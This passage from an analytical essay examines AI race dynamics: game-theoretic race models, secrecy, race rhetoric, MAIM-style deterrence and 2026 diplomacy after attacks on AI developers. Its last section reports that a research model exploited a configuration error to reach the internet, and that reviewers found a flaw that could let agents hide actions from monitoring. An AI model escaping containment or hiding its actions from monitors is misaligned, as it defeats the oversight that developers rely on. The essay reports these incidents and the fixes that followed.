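Finally, foreign governments might refuse to deal with a movement linked to violence. The post expects this of China in particular. The Chinese government's treatment of Falun Gong makes the prediction plausible, but China could sign an AI treaty with other governments without dealing with any protest group. A refusal would do more harm to unofficial meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, which can produce ideas that diplomats later use.

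### A model of the race

A race can make every team less careful even if all of them dread a disaster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, show this with a simple mathematical model, which also helps to identify what an attack would have to change in order to make a race more dangerous. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the model describes them as follows:

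- **Capability (c).** This is a team's skill at building AI. Chance determines it, and every value from 0 to a maximum, μ, is equally likely.
- **Safety (s).** Each team chooses a level of precautions from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- **Winning.** A team's score is its capability minus its safety, c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- **Disaster.** The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
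- **Enmity (e).** This measures how much teams mind a rival's success, from 0 to 1. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster.

Teams with an enmity of 0 don't care who succeeds, while for teams with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more than risk-taking, because a team can never gain more than 1 point by cutting safety. The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

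Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and one leads by 0.2. The follower can win only if its safety is more than 0.2 below the leader's. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can get a payoff of almost s − 0.2 by undercutting it, or s × (1 − e) by letting it win. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without giving the follower a reason to undercut it. It therefore chooses the level at which the two payoffs are equal:

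s − 0.2 = s × (1 − e), which gives s = 0.2 / e

At a low enmity of 0.25, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20 percent. The follower could win with a safety level just under 0.6, but letting the leader win gives it a payoff of 0.6 (0.8 × 0.75), so it has no reason to compete.

At the maximum enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. If the leader kept its safety at 0.8, the follower would get nothing from the leader's success and almost 0.6 from undercutting it, so it would compete. The more capable team wins at either level of enmity, but it takes more risk at the higher level because it faces a follower that would rather risk disaster than lose.

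An attack could increase the danger in this model by making the teams more hostile to each other. A rise in enmity from 0.25 to 0.5 would cut the leader's safety from 0.8 to 0.4 and raise the chance of disaster from 20 to 60 percent. An attack that set back the leading team could have the same effect. If the lead shrank from 0.2 to 0.1 while enmity stayed at 0.25, the leader's safety would also fall to 0.4. An attack on a trailing team would not narrow the lead, but it might still make the teams more hostile.

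### Whether secrecy makes the race safer

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that knowing more about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. They compared teams that know every team's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know no team's capability, including their own.

Two teams that know nothing will choose the same safety level, s. Suppose μ is 1, and one team considers cutting its safety by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by about 0.01, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is enmity. But half the time it would have won anyway, and then the cut only makes a disaster more likely. So the cut is worthwhile only if s × e is more than 0.5. The teams therefore cut their safety to 0.5 if enmity is 1, but have no reason to cut it if enmity is 0.5. With n teams, the formula is s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

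A team that knows only its own capability chooses s = c / (e × (n − 1) + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. With two teams, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
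| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row, but secrecy cannot create it because a developer that hides its results still knows them. Secrecy would move the teams from knowing everyone's capability to knowing only their own. This makes a disaster less likely when μ is 2, but raises the chance of disaster from 42 to 56 percent when μ is 1 and enmity is 0.5.

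The effect of secrecy varies because different teams take risks depending on whether capabilities are public or private. If capabilities are public, a leader takes risks when a rival is close behind. If they are private, a team takes risks when it knows it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weaker still. Such wins are rare when skill matters a lot, so secrecy then makes the race safer.

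Secrecy can also make trust, and therefore agreements between teams, harder to achieve, as Armstrong and colleagues note in a footnote. In their model, if μ is 2, enmity is 0.5 and capabilities are public, the chance of disaster is 23 percent. Secrecy alone would reduce it to 19 percent, but if secrecy also made the teams suspicious enough to raise enmity to 1, the chance would be 33 percent. The model therefore doesn't show that secrecy after an attack would generally make a race either safer or more dangerous.

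The number of teams also affects the chance of disaster. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and both μ and enmity are 1, the chance is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. A government that merged several developers after an attack might make the race safer within its own borders. But if the merger alarmed a foreign rival, the added enmity could outweigh that benefit.

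### What the model leaves out

Enmity is an input to the model, so the model cannot predict whether an attack would increase it. The model also leaves out governments, customers, laws and safety research that improves over time. In the model, all teams are equally hostile to one another, and each makes one choice about safety and cannot pause later. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge some of these simplifications and suggest adding levels of enmity that differ between teams and uncertainty about how safe each team is.

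*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds the option to pause. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete stop to full speed. Racing is an equilibrium and a lasting joint slowdown is not when the danger is low, and the reverse is true when it is high. At levels of danger in between, the firms could settle into either pattern, so the outcome may depend on what each expects the other to do.

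In that model, firms that care more about the distant future are more likely to slow down together. This gives some support to the fear that attacks would make executives hurry, because racing would become more likely if threats to their lives made them care less about the future. However, the model doesn't show that threats have this effect on people, and a board might not share its chief executive's impatience.

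Other models are more pessimistic. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), each player decides when to deploy AI, and a catastrophe would hurt all of them equally whoever caused it. The harm therefore cancels out when a player compares going first with letting a rival go first, so even a worse catastrophe would not deter anyone. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that a state measures its security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone becomes less secure by definition. By contrast, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

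These models disagree largely because they make different assumptions about what people want and what they can do. A government that mainly fears its rival will race under many conditions, while one that mainly fears the technology has a reason to stop if its rival does too. An attack on a developer could affect which fear is stronger, but none of these models shows in which direction.

### Talking about a race

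Describing AI development as a race may encourage one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguish the dangers of this rhetoric from those of an actual race. Both the rhetoric and the race can encourage developers to cut corners on safety. A government that believes its rival is racing may speed up its own work even if the rival is not racing, and the rival may then speed up in response.

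Something similar happened with nuclear missiles. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, but the United States went on to build about a thousand of its own. The supposed gap was only one reason for this expansion, but it made the expansion politically harder to oppose.

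American technology companies were promoting the idea of an AI race with China well before the attacks of April 2026. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a campaign that used newspaper advertisements, white papers and testimony to Congress to argue that China threatens American democracy and that the United States must win at all costs. The investor Marc Andreessen used this argument against AI safety rules, writing that "the single greatest risk of AI" was that China would achieve global dominance.

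After an attack, executives at these companies could also argue that extremists at home were helping China by slowing American developers down, and ask for fewer regulations. But the companies already had strong commercial reasons to talk about China, and they had already persuaded many officials. An attack would probably change the tone of their rhetoric more than the number of people who believe it.

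### Security as a reason for restraint

Governments can also limit a technology because they regard it as a security threat. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their governments and agreed to stop most nuclear tests. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, they limited their defenses against each other's missiles. They reasoned that a country protected from retaliation might be more willing to strike first.

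Hendrycks and colleagues draw on that treaty in their proposal for AI, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, while a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals would sabotage the project before either could happen, covertly if possible and by military force in an extreme case. The huge data centers that such a project needs are hard to hide or bury. A government that understood this would expect an attempt at dominance to fail and might not try. The result could be a stalemate that postpones superintelligence.

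*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the most important activity to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human researchers. To keep deterrence stable, it recommends that states agree on what counts as escalation, inspect one another's projects and refrain from fortifying data centers. It rejects a voluntary moratorium because neither side could check that the other was complying. It also rejects a national crash program to build superintelligence, arguing that China would see the program as a threat and try to stop it.

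In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney object that nuclear deterrence depends on conditions that AI does not meet. A missile launch is unmistakable, and the target usually knows who fired. AI advances in small steps, none of which clearly justifies sabotage, and a country might develop it in secret. A state that sabotaged a rival's data centers would also risk retaliation, possibly with nuclear weapons, so rivals might not believe its threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes.

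Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubted that even a believable threat to destroy a state's AI project would persuade the state to stop, because it would lose about as much by stopping as by having the project destroyed. In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr warned that each side would watch the other with growing paranoia and might start a war by mistake.

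Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without their proposal, MAIM. Under MAIM, states act before a rival gains dominance, so the threat of sabotage can work even if nobody can prove who carried it out. They think an intelligence recursion would take months or years, giving rivals time to respond. They add that even a state determined to race would have to divert money from research to defenses.

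The reply shows that MAIM does not have to resemble nuclear deterrence in every respect, but it is less convincing about the risk of mistakes. A country that sabotages an AI project has to predict what the project would have produced, using information that its rival has strong reasons to hide, whereas a country that retaliates for a nuclear strike knows that the strike has happened.

Mazarr proposes reassurance instead. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so that no single breakthrough would give one country total control. He therefore argues that the United States and China should promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while keeping up with each other and protecting their societies from AI-related disasters. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, similarly propose a security strategy that aims neither to win the race nor to slow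 it.

Others doubt that arms control can work for AI. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) calls traditional arms control unsuitable and proposes alternatives, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. NIPP, a hawkish American defense think tank, argues that governments can't count and cap AI like missiles because it is a general-purpose technology. It adds that China is behind in several important areas and would gain from slowing everyone else down.

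Private attacks could make either kind of restraint harder to maintain. If the United States and China expected sabotage from each other, either might mistake a private group's attack on a data center for a foreign operation. Protection against private attackers could also cause misunderstandings. Office guards would hardly worry China, but it might see a U.S. program to move data centers underground as preparation for a bid for dominance. Mazarr, however, recommends hardening and dispersing AI infrastructure so that no rival can expect to destroy it.

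### Did anyone speed up in 2026?

One of the clearest changes of pace in 2026 was a slowdown caused by OpenAI's own AI. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes new offline environments for training and testing.

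The pause shows that a leading developer can stop some of its work without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But it ended within weeks, and its purpose was to contain the models so that training could continue. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported finding several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, though the two groups had not verified this.

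Governments also began to cooperate. In late September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The agreement included a channel for reporting incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Like the direct line set up after the Cuban missile crisis, the channel is meant to stop an accident from turning into a conflict.

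Before Trump and Xi met again, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks should help both countries avoid misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models and keep human judgment in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. At the meeting in Shenzhen, China, on November 19, the two presidents agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

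The talks suggest that governments can treat AI as a security matter and still choose some restraint, but not that the race is ending. Neither government agreed to build less powerful AI, and the United States kept its limits on selling advanced chips to China. Bessent said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences.

The talks show that the April attacks did not stop Washington and Beijing from discussing the dangers of AI. This weakens the case that a single attack would prevent such discussions, although a longer campaign could still make unofficial contacts harder. The talks do not settle whether China would shun a movement linked to violence, because Beijing was negotiating with Washington, not with AI safety groups.

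Neither OpenAI nor the two governments said these decisions were connected with the physical attacks. The Trump administration also gave different reasons for its other AI measures that year, including its voluntary accord with developers. For now, the claim that attacks speed up AI development therefore rests on reasoning about how frightened people and rival states behave. A small effect would be easy to miss, since a developer could shorten a safety test by a week without telling anyone why. Internal schedules would be better evidence if they showed how much time developers had planned for safety tests before April 2026 and how much they spent on them afterwards.
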